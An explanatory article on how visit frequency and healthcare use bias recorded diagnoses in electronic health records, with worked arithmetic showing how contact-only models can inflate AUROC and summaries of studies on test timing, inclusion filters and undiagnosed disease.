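# Detection bias from healthcare use in prediction models built on electronic health records

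## What is detection bias in electronic health records?

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file that a hospital, clinic or general practice keeps on a patient. It holds visits, diagnoses, test results, prescriptions, and doctors' and nurses' notes. More than 80% of hospitals and close to 90% of office-based practices in the United States have adopted EHRs, according to *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research* (Gianfrancesco and Goldstein, 2021). Because these records already exist and cover millions of people, researchers use them to build prediction models. A prediction model is a computer program that identifies patterns in past patients' records that tended to come before a diagnosis, then uses them to estimate each new patient's risk of the disease.

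Detection bias is an error that occurs when doctors are more likely to find and record a disease in people they examine more often. Epidemiologists also call it surveillance bias or ascertainment bias. It can occur outside prediction models and electronic records. *Detection bias*, an entry in the online Catalog of Bias, defines it as "systematic differences between groups in how outcomes are determined". It gives the example of prostate biopsies, which miss more cancers in men with large prostates because the needle is harder to place correctly. In health records, the groups often differ simply in how often they see a doctor.

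### One illness, two records

EHR systems were developed around billing, scheduling and patient care, and research came later. An entry exists only if a patient came, a clinician looked, and someone wrote down the finding. *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* (Verheij, Curcin and colleagues, 2018) starts its list of 13 possible biases with this dependence on care, noting that someone has to take a patient's blood pressure before a reading can enter the record. George Hripcsak and David Albers argued more generally in 2013 that a health record reflects the patient's body only through the process of health care, with its habits and delays, so anyone who wants to learn about disease from records has to study that process as well.

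A 55-year-old woman might have type 2 diabetes, in which the body stops using insulin properly and sugar builds up in the blood, but feel well and not know she is ill. Her HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past two or three months, might be 7.2%, above the 6.5% threshold for diabetes.

Suppose she sees a doctor every month for her blood pressure and a bad knee. In March the doctor notices that she has gained weight and orders an HbA1c test. The test shows 7.2%, and a repeat in April is similar. The doctor enters a code for type 2 diabetes and prescribes metformin, the usual first drug. By December her record contains twelve care contacts (recorded encounters with the health system), a dozen weights and blood pressures, a diagnosis code, and several HbA1c results and prescriptions.

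The same woman, with the same blood sugar, might instead go a year without a visit. If she had once registered with the clinic, her record would hold her name, date of birth and address, but no weight, HbA1c or diagnosis code. A researcher who sorts patients by diagnosis code would then put her among the people without diabetes. Gianfrancesco and Goldstein warn against this because a code is fairly good evidence that a patient has the disease, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that she does not.

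*The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the level of a substance in the blood, which exists whether or not anyone measures it, from the recorded value, which exists only if a laboratory runs the test. In the year without visits, the woman's blood sugar is as high as before, but her recorded value is undefined rather than lost, because no laboratory tested her blood.

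Undiagnosed diabetes is common. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey interviews a sample of the population at home and tests their blood in mobile centres, whether or not they ever see a doctor. From the survey's 2021–2023 round, *Prevalence of Total, Diagnosed, and Undiagnosed Diabetes in Adults* (Gwira, Fryar and Gu, 2024) estimates that 15.8% of US adults had diabetes. This includes 4.5% of adults, slightly more than a quarter of those with the disease, whom no health professional had told that they had it. The percentage of adults with undiagnosed diabetes rose with age, from 1.3% of those in their twenties and thirties to 6.8% of those aged 60 and over.

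### Two stages of data creation

Statisticians divide the process that produces health record data into two stages. The visit stage determines whether and when a patient has contact with the healthcare system. The test stage determines whether a clinician takes a given measurement at that contact. *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data with Shared Random Effects* (Yang, Shi and Mukherjee, 2026) shows how infrequent testing can be, using data from All of Us, a large US research programme that collects health records. Even among patients with at least one glucose result, the median patient had glucose measured at only 9.1% of outpatient visits. Frequent visits therefore do not guarantee that a patient has been tested for diabetes.

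The visit stage leads to what epidemiologists call informed presence. People mostly see a doctor for a reason, so being in the record, or being in it often, is itself information about a person's health. Catalog of Bias' *Informed presence bias* gives pregnancy as an example. Pregnant women attend appointments for months, and each one is a chance for somebody to notice depression, so depression may look more common in pregnancy than it is. Informed presence describes who appears in the data and how often. It overlaps with detection bias, which is the error that follows when an analyst treats the conditions doctors found in those people as a fair count of the conditions they had.

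Clinicians' expectations affect who gets tested. A doctor is more likely to order a diabetes test for an obese patient than for a thin one. Conderino, Anthopolos and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data*, call this diagnostic suspicion bias. They studied 454,612 New Yorkers aged 18 to 44 who had attended one large medical centre. Patients recorded as diabetic averaged 44.9 encounters, and everyone else averaged 14.3. Of the patients the researchers' rule classed as free of diabetes, 56% had no glucose or HbA1c result on file. Most of these untested patients surely didn't have diabetes, since it is rare at that age. Assuming that untested patients don't have diabetes would miss far more cases in a population of 70-year-olds.

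The gap between 44.9 and 14.3 is hard to interpret, though, because cause and effect can run both ways. Frequent visits give doctors more chances to find diabetes, and once they have found it, they call the patient back to manage it. The same problem affects a finding from UK Biobank, a British research project that took blood from every participant at enrolment, without a clinician deciding who needed a test. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared HbA1c in that blood with the participants' medical records. Of the people whose HbA1c was in the diabetes range, 19% had no diagnosis or treatment on record. Among all the people in that range, 99% of those who had also had an HbA1c test in ordinary care during the previous year had a record of diabetes, compared with only 39% of those who had not. Some of this difference comes from testing that revealed the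 disease, but some may come from routine monitoring of people already diagnosed, as Jeong and colleagues point out.

### Why some people visit more than others

If people went to the doctor only as often as their health required, visit frequency, the number of contacts in a stated period, would be a crude measure of illness and would do little harm. Illness does drive contact. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) compared the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics with the grade of general health that anaesthetists assign before an operation. Patients in grade 4, who have severe disease, had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as patients in grade 1, who are healthy.

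How often people see a doctor also depends on their access to care, including money, insurance, distance, and whether they can get time off work. According to Quartz, countries that pay doctors for each patient they see tend to have more visits than countries that pay a salary or a fixed sum per patient. The United States is an exception, probably because patients there often pay much of the bill themselves. In 2023, by the OECD's count, people in Sweden and Mexico saw a doctor in person fewer than three times on average, while people in Korea did so 18 times. Differences in illness alone would not explain a gap this large.

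How often patients are seen also depends on their habits and the clinic's. Some people go for a check-up every spring, and others wait until something hurts. Clinics differ in how soon they ask patients back. *Denominators Matter*, an analysis of 1.8 million US patients, found a median gap between visits of 46, 56 or 66 days depending on the practice, although differences in the patients may explain some of that. Policy also affects testing. Verheij and colleagues describe how payment rules in the United Kingdom led to nearly complete blood pressure records for the whole population, while Dutch rules led to complete records only for people with a known chronic disease. A blood pressure reading was therefore a much stronger sign of chronic disease in a Dutch record from that period than in a British one.

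A visit count combines the effects of patients' health, their insurance, and their doctors' scheduling habits. Twelve visits in a year may be due to heart failure, generous insurance, or a doctor who likes to see everyone monthly.

Detection bias can make an estimate too high or too low. It often makes frequent visitors appear sicker than they are, but Yang and colleagues note that limited access can reduce visits among the sickest patients, so analysts cannot tell in advance which way an estimate will be off. Catalog of Bias describes a study of skin cancer in which current smokers had a lower risk of basal cell carcinoma, a common and usually slow-growing form, than people who had never smoked. The smokers had also had fewer skin examinations, which may explain some of the difference.

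A record can be sparse because the patient was dying. Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011), in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, used an automated search to find 18,715 pneumonia cases and sorted them by severity. The class rated healthiest had almost twice the death rate of the next healthiest. When the researchers read the files, they found that some of these patients had arrived gravely ill and died in the emergency department, where staff had little time to write down symptoms, so they looked healthy in the record apart from the death. A model that treated a sparse record as a sign of good health would misjudge these patients.

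### How a prediction study works

To build a prediction model, researchers first fix an index date for each patient, which is when the model makes its prediction. The inputs come from a period before that date, called the lookback window, and the outcome comes from after it. In the study by Jeong and colleagues, the index date was the day of enrolment in UK Biobank, and the inputs summarised the year before. Of the 627 input columns, 48 described only healthcare use, over windows of 30 to 365 days. In one version of the study, the models predicted whether a first diagnosis or relevant prescription would appear within one, two or five years.

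A prediction model learns from the recorded diagnosis, which can be late or otherwise differ from the patient's true state. Among participants whose first record of diabetes appeared in the year after enrolment, 48% already had an HbA1c in the diabetes range on the index date. One blood value does not amount to a diagnosis, but for many of these people the model was probably predicting when a doctor would notice the disease. The rule used to identify an outcome from the record can also depend on visits. Conderino and colleagues counted patients as diabetic if they had two visits with a diabetes code, one such visit plus two high HbA1c results, or a prescription for certain diabetes drugs. A patient who came only once was unlikely to qualify without such a prescription.

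Researchers then test the model on patients whose outcomes they did not use to train it. The most common score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if a model gives risks of 0.40 and 0.15 to two patients who are later diagnosed, and 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02 to four who are not, it ranks the case at 0.40 above all four non-cases and the case at 0.15 above all but the one at 0.30. That is seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875.

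Sensitivity is the share of cases that the model flags at a given threshold. If doctors follow up everyone with a predicted risk above 0.20, they catch one of the two cases, a sensitivity of 50%. If they lower the threshold to 0.12, they catch both. The patient at 0.30 is a false alarm at both thresholds.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a thousand people a 10% risk, about a hundred of them should get the diagnosis. Calibration is separate from ranking. The six risks above average 17%, but a third of the patients became cases. Doubling every risk would raise the average to 34% without changing the AUROC, because the patients would stay in the same order.

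All three scores depend on which patients count as cases, and the researchers take this from the record. Suppose that the patient at 0.30 has diabetes but no doctor has ever tested her. The model then ranks all three people with diabetes above the three without it, so its AUROC measured against the disease itself is 1. Now suppose that the researchers add visit counts to the inputs, and the new model lowers her risk to 0.01 because she seldom sees a doctor. The AUROC measured against the record rises from 0.875 to 1, but the AUROC measured against the disease falls from 1 to 0.67, because she now ranks below all three people without diabetes.

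The researchers see only that the model's score against the health records has improved. They seldom have blood samples from everyone to check who has the disease, so they usually can't tell whether the model is ranking people by disease or by their contact with care.

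## How can visit frequency make a model look accurate?

Healthcare use can raise a model's measured accuracy when doctors record the outcome, when past visits supply the inputs, and when researchers choose which patients to include. Simple arithmetic shows how large the effect can be, even for a model with no information about illness.

### More visits, more recorded cases

Take people who have the disease, and suppose that at every visit the doctor has the same chance, s, of finding and recording it. The chance of missing it at one visit is 1 − s. If the visits are independent of one another, the chance of missing it at all n visits is (1 − s)ⁿ. The chance of a recorded diagnosis is therefore:

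1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If s is 0.2, one visit gives a 20% chance of a diagnosis, two give 36%, and six give 74%.

In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people, half visit a doctor once during the outcome period and half visit six times. In each group, 10%, or 500 people, have the disease. If each visit has an independent 20% chance of detecting it, doctors record 500 × 0.2 = 100 cases in the one-visit group and 500 × (1 − 0.8⁶) ≈ 369 in the six-visit group. The recorded rates are therefore 2.0% and 7.4%, although the true rate is 10% in both groups.

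Suppose a model knows only which group each person belongs to, and flags everyone in the six-visit group. It catches 369 of the 469 recorded cases, a sensitivity of 79%. It also flags 4,631 of the 9,531 people with no recorded diagnosis, or 49%. When a model sorts people into just two groups, many pairs of a case and a non-case are ties, and each tie counts as half a correct ranking. This gives a short formula:

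AUROC = ½ × (1 + share of cases flagged − share of non-cases flagged)

Measured against recorded diagnoses, the AUROC here is ½ × (1 + 0.787 − 0.486), or about 0.65. But the model flags 500 of the 1,000 people who are ill and 4,500 of the 9,000 who are well, which is 50% of each group. Its AUROC for the true disease is therefore 0.50, no better than chance.

A calibration check would not expose the problem. If the model gave everyone in the one-visit group a risk of 2.0% and everyone in the six-visit group a risk of 7.4%, its predictions would match the recorded rates exactly.

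The size of the effect depends on how easy the disease is to miss. The table shows the same 10,000 people, with only s varying.

| Chance of recording a true case at each visit (s) | Recorded cases, one-visit group | Recorded cases, six-visit group | AUROC against the record | AUROC against true disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 57 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 369 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 492 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
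| 0.9 | 450 | 500 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Doctors usually record an obvious disease the first time they see a patient with it, so extra visits add little. Visit frequency can cause much more bias for mild or silent conditions. *Vaccines, Bias, and the Perils of Non-peer-reviewed Studies*, a commentary, describes this pattern in a comparison of vaccinated and unvaccinated children. The vaccinated children saw a doctor about seven times a year and the unvaccinated about twice. Common, mild conditions appeared more often in the vaccinated children's records, but rare, severe ones such as cancer did not. If s is 0.2, the formula predicts a recorded diagnosis for 79% of affected children who made seven visits and 36% of those who made two, even if the condition is equally common in both groups.

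The formula probably overstates how many cases repeated visits find, because some cases are much harder to find than others. Suppose that doctors have a 40% chance per visit of finding the disease in half of the patients who have it, and no chance in the other half, perhaps because nobody orders the right test. The average chance is still 20%, and doctors still find 100 cases after one visit. After six visits, they now find only 238, and the AUROC of the model that uses only visit frequency drops from 0.65 to 0.61.

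Jeong and colleagues found signs of this with anaemia, a shortage of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. They followed UK Biobank participants who had low haemoglobin at enrolment but no recorded diagnosis or treatment. Within a year of the first abnormal result in general practice, 38% had a recorded diagnosis of anaemia. Among people still undiagnosed at a second abnormal result at least 90 days later, the figure was 24%, presumably because doctors had already diagnosed the easier cases. Some doctors may also have judged that a slightly low value did not need a diagnosis.

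There is evidence of the same process in dementia. *Detection Bias in EHR-Based Research on Clinical Exposures and Dementia* followed 228,392 participants in UK Biobank and All of Us. People were more likely to receive a dementia diagnosis in the short term after being diagnosed with almost any condition examined, and for most conditions the link weakened with time. We would expect this pattern if a new illness brought people to the clinic, where a doctor noticed their memory problems. Early dementia could also produce some of this pattern if it led to falls or missed medicines before anyone recognised it.

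### False diagnoses also accumulate

More visits also mean more chances to record a disease that the patient doesn't have. A clinic may enter a code for a disease that the doctor merely suspects, in order to justify billing for a test. This is a rule-out code, and it can stay in the record after the test comes back negative. If each visit adds a false code with probability f, the chance that a person without the disease has at least one after n visits is:

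1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose f is 0.01, so that one visit in a hundred leaves a false code. Of the 4,500 people without the disease in each group, 45 would have a false code in the one-visit group and 263 in the six-visit group. The record would then hold 777 apparent cases, of which 308, or 40%, would be false. A small error rate matters this much because people without the disease outnumber those with it by nine to one.

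The two formulas combine into one for the share of people with a recorded diagnosis, where p is the true prevalence:

p × [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ] + (1 − p) × [1 − (1 − f)ⁿ]

Recorded prevalence is 2.9% in the one-visit group and 12.6% in the six-visit group, compared with a true prevalence of 10%. In the six-visit group, the disease looks more common than it is even though doctors have missed about a quarter of the cases. The AUROC of the model that uses only visit frequency rises from 0.65 to 0.67.

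Goldstein and colleagues argued in 2016 that more visits reduce missed cases and increase false ones, according to the blog Healthcare Economist. The blog also quotes their citation of a study by Quan and colleagues, which found that codes captured 9.3% of true cases of weight loss and 83.1% of metastatic cancer, with other conditions in between. McGee, Haneuse and colleagues (2022), in *On the Nature of Informative Presence Bias*, treat the whole problem as misclassification, meaning that the record puts people in the wrong category. They showed that bias arises in different settings once overdiagnosis is possible as well as underdiagnosis. Researchers who know the error rates can calculate the true prevalence from the record, as *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* demonstrates with codes for chronic hepatitis C. To do this, they need some patients whose true status they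 know.

### How the inputs reveal who visits often

In a real study, the model uses visits from before the index date, while doctors record the outcome at visits after it. Visit frequency can therefore help the model only if people who visited often before that date tend to visit often afterward. Suppose that a fifth of the people who used to go six times now go once, and a fifth of those who used to go once now go six times. A model that uses only the earlier visit counts would then have an AUROC of 0.59 instead of 0.65.

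Leaving the visit count out of the inputs doesn't solve the problem, because other inputs depend on it. Suppose that a fifth of the people in each group have hay fever, that it is unrelated to the disease, and that it has a 20% chance of being recorded at each visit. Hay fever will appear in the records of 200 people in the one-visit group and 738 in the six-visit group. If everyone keeps visiting at the same rate, 6.2% of the people with a hay fever code will later have the disease recorded, compared with 4.5% of everyone else, so the model would learn that hay fever predicts the disease.

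With more codes, the model can estimate visit frequency almost exactly. Suppose everyone has ten minor complaints like this. People in the one-visit group would have an average of two on record, and people in the six-visit group about seven. A cut-off of five codes would put about 97% of people in the right group. A model that used this cut-off instead of a visit count would have an AUROC of 0.64, almost the same as that of the model given the number of visits.

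Tests can have the same effect. Many models include presence markers, inputs that show only that a test took place, not its result. Prescriptions and referrals also show that someone has seen a doctor.

Jeong and colleagues tested how well real records predict whether a person's disease has been diagnosed. Among participants whose blood results were in the disease range, they predicted who had the condition on record, using details such as age, sex, recent contacts and prescriptions, but no diagnosis codes. The AUROC was 0.88 for diabetes, 0.70 for chronic kidney disease and 0.67 for anaemia. Among participants in the diabetes range, the share with a recorded diagnosis rose from 20% in the tenth with the lowest predicted chance of a record to 98% in the tenth with the highest. Routine monitoring of people already diagnosed probably inflates the diabetes figure.

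Recorded diagnoses can mislead in this way outside prediction models too. *Observational intensity bias associated with illness adjustment* (Wennberg, Staiger and colleagues, 2013) compared death rates between regions of the United States using claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Such comparisons often adjust for how ill the residents are, using a score based on recorded diagnoses. After this adjustment, the fifth of regions with the most doctor visits had 46.4 deaths per 1,000 people, 18% fewer than the 56.3 in the fifth with the fewest visits. When the researchers corrected the score for the number of visits, the rates were similar. More visits had produced more diagnoses, so residents looked sicker than they were, which made an ordinary death rate look good. A prediction model with the same diagnoses as inputs would also count the extra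 codes as extra illness.

The records of people with poor access to care leave out illnesses that they have. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) compared the records of 134,513 All of Us participants with their survey answers about their illnesses and whether they had delayed care or struggled to pay for it in the past year. For 29 of 37 conditions, participants who had delayed care or struggled to pay were more likely to report an illness that was missing from their record. The differences were modest. Among participants who reported high blood pressure, 47% of those who had delayed care or struggled to pay had no record of it, compared with 41% of the others.

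Zink and colleagues then built a model to predict a new diabetes diagnosis within two years. Its sensitivity, the share of new cases it identified, was 66% among people without access problems, 58% among those who struggled to pay, and 57% among those who had delayed care. When the researchers added self-reported illnesses to the model, sensitivity among those who struggled to pay rose to 69%. The reported margins of error are under one percentage point, which seems too narrow because only 0.6% of the 52,046 people in this part of the study, or about 310, had a new diagnosis. A sensitivity based on 100 cases would have a margin of about ten points either way. The AUROC did not differ significantly between the groups. Some people with poor access may also have had undiagnosed diabetes, and the researchers counted them as non-cases.

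The 10,000-person example assumes that ill people don't visit more often than healthy people, which is rarely true. If instead 15% of the six-visit group and 5% of the one-visit group have the disease, visit frequency does help predict illness, and a model that uses only visit frequency has an AUROC of 0.64 against the true disease. Against the recorded diagnoses, with s = 0.2 and no false codes, its AUROC is 0.72. A researcher with only the record could calculate only the 0.72.

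### Rules about who enters the study

Researchers usually leave out patients whose records seem too thin, typically by requiring a minimum number of visits, tests or prescriptions. *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"* (Weber, Adams and colleagues, 2017) tested combinations of 16 such filters on the records of 12 million patients. Only 35.0% of all patients had any diagnosis on file, compared with 90.9% of those with at least one medication. In a separate database of insurance claims, most of the filters selected people who were older and more likely to be female, and could remove many people whose data were complete.

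Rules that require patients to have certain data also favour sick people. Rusanov and colleagues counted the days with data in the year before each of their 10,000 patients received an anaesthetic. They judged health by the anaesthetist's grade, because a score calculated from the record would itself depend on how much the record contained. The sickest patients had five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthiest, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders, after adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, type of procedure and similar factors. Just over half of all the patients had no medication orders in that year, so a study that required one would exclude them, and they were disproportionately the healthy ones.

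The 1,802 pregnant women and living organ donors in the sample were an exception. Nearly all were in good health, but they averaged 6.5 days with laboratory results, compared with 3.4 for everyone else, because doctors test these groups routinely. All the patients came from one medical centre and its affiliated hospitals, so the ratios might differ in a general practice.

The effect on prevalence follows from how many ill and healthy people satisfy the rule. If p is the prevalence among all patients, a the share of ill people who satisfy the rule, and b the share of healthy people who do, the prevalence in the study is:

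p × a ÷ [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

For example, if 10% of a clinic's patients have the disease, and 90% of ill patients but only 50% of healthy ones have at least two visits, then requiring two visits raises the prevalence in the study group to 16.7%. A model trained on this group would overestimate risk for the clinic's patients as a whole.

In *The effect of number of healthcare visits on study sample selection*, Rasmussen-Torvik, Furmanchuk and colleagues (2020) measured how requiring more visits changed recorded disease prevalence in three health systems in the American Midwest. They started with adults who had at least two visits in 2016, then raised the minimum one visit at a time to six. At each step, the recorded prevalence of heart attack, persistent asthma and diabetic kidney disease rose in all three systems. By six visits, the sample had shrunk by nearly half, and the prevalence of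 heart attack had risen by 57% in one system and 36% in another. In the first of these, the stricter rule therefore removed at most about a fifth of patients with a heart attack on record. Among people aged 46 to 65, the increases were 68% and 37%, so limiting the age range did not bring the systems closer together.

Rasmussen-Torvik and colleagues give two reasons for the rise. People with more visits have fuller records, and a higher minimum removes healthy people. Their figures don't show how much each reason contributes. In the 10,000-person example, a two-visit minimum would raise the recorded prevalence from 4.7% to 7.4% even though both groups are equally ill. Rusanov and colleagues' results make it likely that real illness also contributes, because the anaesthetists judged patients' health separately from the amount of data.

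Requiring a minimum number of visits can make a model look more accurate by excluding people with little in their records, for whom its predictions would be worst. The score then applies only to the patients who remain. The same rule can also hide the effect of visit frequency. With a two-visit minimum, everyone left in the example has made six visits, so the score of the model that uses only visit frequency would fall to 0.50.

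The largest distortion comes from applying a rule to cases alone. To remove false codes, many researchers count a patient as a case only if a diagnosis code appears at two separate visits. Rasmussen-Torvik and colleagues cite a study of rheumatoid arthritis in which requiring more codes raised the share of apparent cases that were real from 33% to 57%. In the example, with f at 0.01, a two-visit rule would cut the number of false cases in the six-visit group from 263 to about 7. But nobody in the one-visit group could count as a case, however ill they were. Doctors would find the disease at two or more visits in 172 of the 500 ill people in the six-visit group, and the model that uses only visit frequency would identify all 172. Even without any false cases, its AUROC against recorded diagnoses would rise from 0.65 to 0.75, while its AUROC against the true disease would still be 0.50.

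Researchers can reduce this distortion by requiring the comparison group to have frequent contact with the health system too. *Developing a phenotype risk score for tic disorders*, a study of patients at Vanderbilt's medical centre, required people without a tic disorder to have diagnosis codes on five separate days over three consecutive years. This excluded people who got most of their care elsewhere, whose tics might never have appeared in Vanderbilt's records. It probably also made the comparison group sicker than the general public.

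## How well can a model predict from the pattern of care alone?

A contact-only model, like the visit-frequency model in the 10,000-person example, uses the number and timing of a patient's visits or tests, but no results, diagnoses or drug names. In practice, researchers train it alongside the model they want to check. If the two perform about equally well, the full model may be doing little more than identifying patients who are in frequent contact with care.

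### Building the comparison model

Useful inputs include the number of days with a test, the average gap between contacts, the time since the last contact, the length of the record, and the number of visits in the past month, quarter and year.

The woman with an HbA1c of 7.2% sees a doctor every month. If she also did so the year before, and the index date is 1 March, just before her first HbA1c test, her inputs would be twelve visits in the past year, three in the past 90 days, and an average gap of about 30 days. If she had stayed away, they would be no visits and more than a year since her last contact. Her blood sugar is the same in both cases, so any difference in her predicted risk comes from contact. A contact-only model that gave the frequent visitor a higher risk would score well, because her doctor records diabetes within weeks.

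For a fair comparison, the contact-only model and the full model should use the same patients, index dates, outcomes and test set, and preferably the same learning method. If the contact-only model is a simple regression and the full model is a large neural network, the gap between their scores reflects both the extra data and the better method. Age also matters, because older people see doctors more often and have more disease. Researchers can give age and sex to both models and train a third model on age and sex alone. Comparing the third model with the one that adds only contact data shows how much contact adds.

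Some inputs show what doctors suspected as well as how much contact a patient had with them. Doctors order troponin tests when they suspect a heart attack, so the number of these tests reflects that concern. The total number of testing days shows only how often doctors tested the patient.

A baseline that counts diagnosis codes contains still more medical information. In *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025) counted how often each of 388 groups of diagnosis and drug codes appeared in a patient's record, both in the past year and before that. They tested the counts on EHRSHOT, a public set of Stanford patient records. Judged on each patient's earliest prediction, models using these counts had the best AUROC on five of eight tasks. They beat a pretrained transformer (a neural network that processes sequences) on most tasks. Code counts are hard to beat as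 a baseline, but they mix the diseases a patient has had with how often someone recorded them. Frequent healthcare encounters were among the strongest predictors of a long hospital stay.

Record length can also reveal how much follow-up a patient has. Suppose that a hospital's data run from 2010 to 2020 and every patient's record starts in 2010. A patient with an index date in 2012 has a two-year record, and doctors have eight more years to record the disease. A patient with an index date in 2019 has a nine-year record and only one year of follow-up. A model could then learn to predict a low risk for patients with long records only because their data end soon. *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (2026) describes this problem in models that predict the time until an event. If a model can detect when an input was acquired, it can infer how much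 follow-up was available. Researchers can avoid this by using an outcome period of the same length for everyone.

### Why the scores cannot be subtracted

A contact-only score above 0.5 means that the pattern of care helps predict the recorded outcome. The score combines the effects of illness and detection, as in the 10,000-person example, so we can't tell from it why the pattern is predictive.

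The difference in AUROC between the full model and the contact-only model doesn't measure how much medical information contributes, because AUROCs aren't additive and because visits and results carry overlapping information. For example, someone whose kidneys are failing has abnormal blood results and also has more blood tests.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that contact and test results each give a patient a score, and that these scores follow bell curves with the same spread among cases and non-cases. Let d be the distance between the average case and the average non-case, in standard deviations. Then:

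AUROC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the distances for contact and results are d₁ and d₂, and r is the correlation between the two scores within each group, the best combination of them has:

d² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2 × r × d₁ × d₂) ÷ (1 − r²)

Suppose a model using only contact has an AUROC of 0.65 (d₁ = 0.54) and a model using only results has an AUROC of 0.70 (d₂ = 0.74). A model using both has an AUROC of 0.74 if the two are uncorrelated and 0.71 if their correlation is 0.5. With a correlation of 0.5, adding results to contact raises the AUROC by 0.06. Contact appears to contribute 0.15 if the researcher adds it first, starting from an AUROC of 0.50, but only about 0.01 if the researcher adds it after results.

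*Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) predicts bloodstream infections linked to central lines, which are tubes that staff place in a large vein. Missing values were informative, partly because staff take fewer measurements of patients who are doing well. Yet three methods of handling missing data performed about equally well with or without markers showing which values were missing. The recorded values may already have contained most of the same information as the markers.

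Researchers can compare a model that uses only patients' contact with care to one that also uses the rest of the record. The gain measures how much the other data improve the ranking of patients by risk once contact is known. It usually understates how well test results would predict by themselves.

### The timing of laboratory tests

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared how well a laboratory test's result and the time the doctor ordered it predicted survival. They studied 272 types of test in 669,452 patients who had contact with two Boston hospitals in the year starting July 2005. They measured survival by whether the patient was alive three years after that year ended.

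They first found that, after adjusting for age, sex and race, merely having a test was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die, and for the other 22 they were less likely to die. The 22 included cholesterol tests and the prostate test PSA, which doctors at these hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups. A test order can therefore be a sign of illness, or a sign that a fairly healthy person attends check-ups.

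The time of a white blood cell count can help predict survival. Doctors often order this test when they suspect an infection, and a normal count is about 4,000 to 10,000 cells per microlitre. Among patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of patients with a low count at 4 pm and 91.4% with a high count at that hour. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they think the patient is sick. Many of the patients tested at night were already in hospital, but this explained only part of the association between the hour and survival.

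The time between tests also helped predict survival. Among patients with a normal white cell count less than a day after their previous one, 78.9% survived, compared with 95.3% of those with a high count at least a year after their previous one.

Agniel and colleagues then built separate models for each type of test. Every model used the patient's age, sex and race. Some added the test's value and whether the laboratory had flagged it as high or low, and others added the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same type. Enough patients had two consecutive tests to build these models for 210 types. For 36 of them, neither results nor timing improved predictions of survival beyond age, sex and race alone. Timing predicted survival better than results did for 118 of the remaining 174 (68%).

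Much of this lead seems to come from the gap between tests. The gap was the best single input for 76 of the 210 types, while the test's value was best for 56 and the hour for 47. When the researchers used only one test per patient, which left no gap to measure, the value was best for 106 of 248 types and the hour for 104.

The figure of 118 out of 174 doesn't mean that timing is generally more useful than blood results, because each model used only one type of test and a randomly chosen observation. One potassium result reveals little about a patient's overall health, while a test at 4 am may reflect a doctor's judgement of the patient's whole condition. Agniel and colleagues kept the models simple to compare the two kinds of information, and noted that a serious survival model would also include diseases, drugs, smoking and family history. For 127 of the 210 types of test, a model with both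 timing and results predicted survival better than a model with either one alone.

Detection bias can explain little of the survival result, because the hospitals identified deaths mainly by matching patients to a US government death register, which includes people whether or not they had been seeing a doctor. Timing probably predicted survival because doctors test sick people more urgently. In a repeat analysis of readmission to hospital within 30 days, an outcome that is itself a contact with care, the timing of tests was a better predictor than their results for 56 of 70 types of test (80%).

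### Complications in cancer patients

Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, trained a contact-only model to check their main model. They used the records of 3,905 patients treated at a Munich university hospital for ovarian cancer or multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer. The main model, a transformer, received the results of 39 routine blood tests from a period of 10 to 30 days and predicted which of 162 complications would enter the record for the first time in the next 720 days. The complications included kidney disease, infections and heart failure.

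The researchers tested the models on 390 patients whose records they had not used for training. The table shows the average AUROC.

| Model | Inputs | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Sequence of blood results, with age and sex | 0.734 |
| Boosted trees, summaries | 443 features, such as each test's last value, average, slope and number of measurements | 0.710 |
| Logistic regression, binned counts | Number of results in each tenth of each test's range, with age and sex | 0.692 |
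| Boosted trees, binned counts | Same as above | 0.664 |
| Contact-only model | Counts and time span only | 0.649 |
| Transformer, shuffled | Blood results with the identities of the tests mixed up | 0.57 |

Under the bell-curve formula, the blood results alone would predict better than the testing pattern alone, even though the contact-only model's margin above chance (0.149) is 64% of the transformer's (0.234). If testing patterns and blood results were uncorrelated, the blood results alone would need an AUROC of about 0.69 for the combined model to reach 0.734. If the blood results already contained everything useful in the testing pattern, their AUROC alone would be 0.73. These figures are rough because the formula describes a single outcome, while the scores are averages across many complications.

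The shuffled test supports this. It put values in the wrong positions, such as a sodium value in the position for haemoglobin, which kept the number and spacing of testing days but removed the medical meaning. The transformer's AUROC fell to 0.57, so it depended heavily on which test each value came from. However, 0.57 is a poor estimate of how much testing patterns can predict, since the contact-only model scored 0.649 without any blood results. The misplaced values probably misled the transformer.

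The transformer's input also contained limited information about doctors' decisions. Only 43.1% of the possible results had been measured, and a separate model filled in the rest before the data reached the transformer. The input therefore showed which days a patient had blood taken, but not which tests the doctor had ordered.

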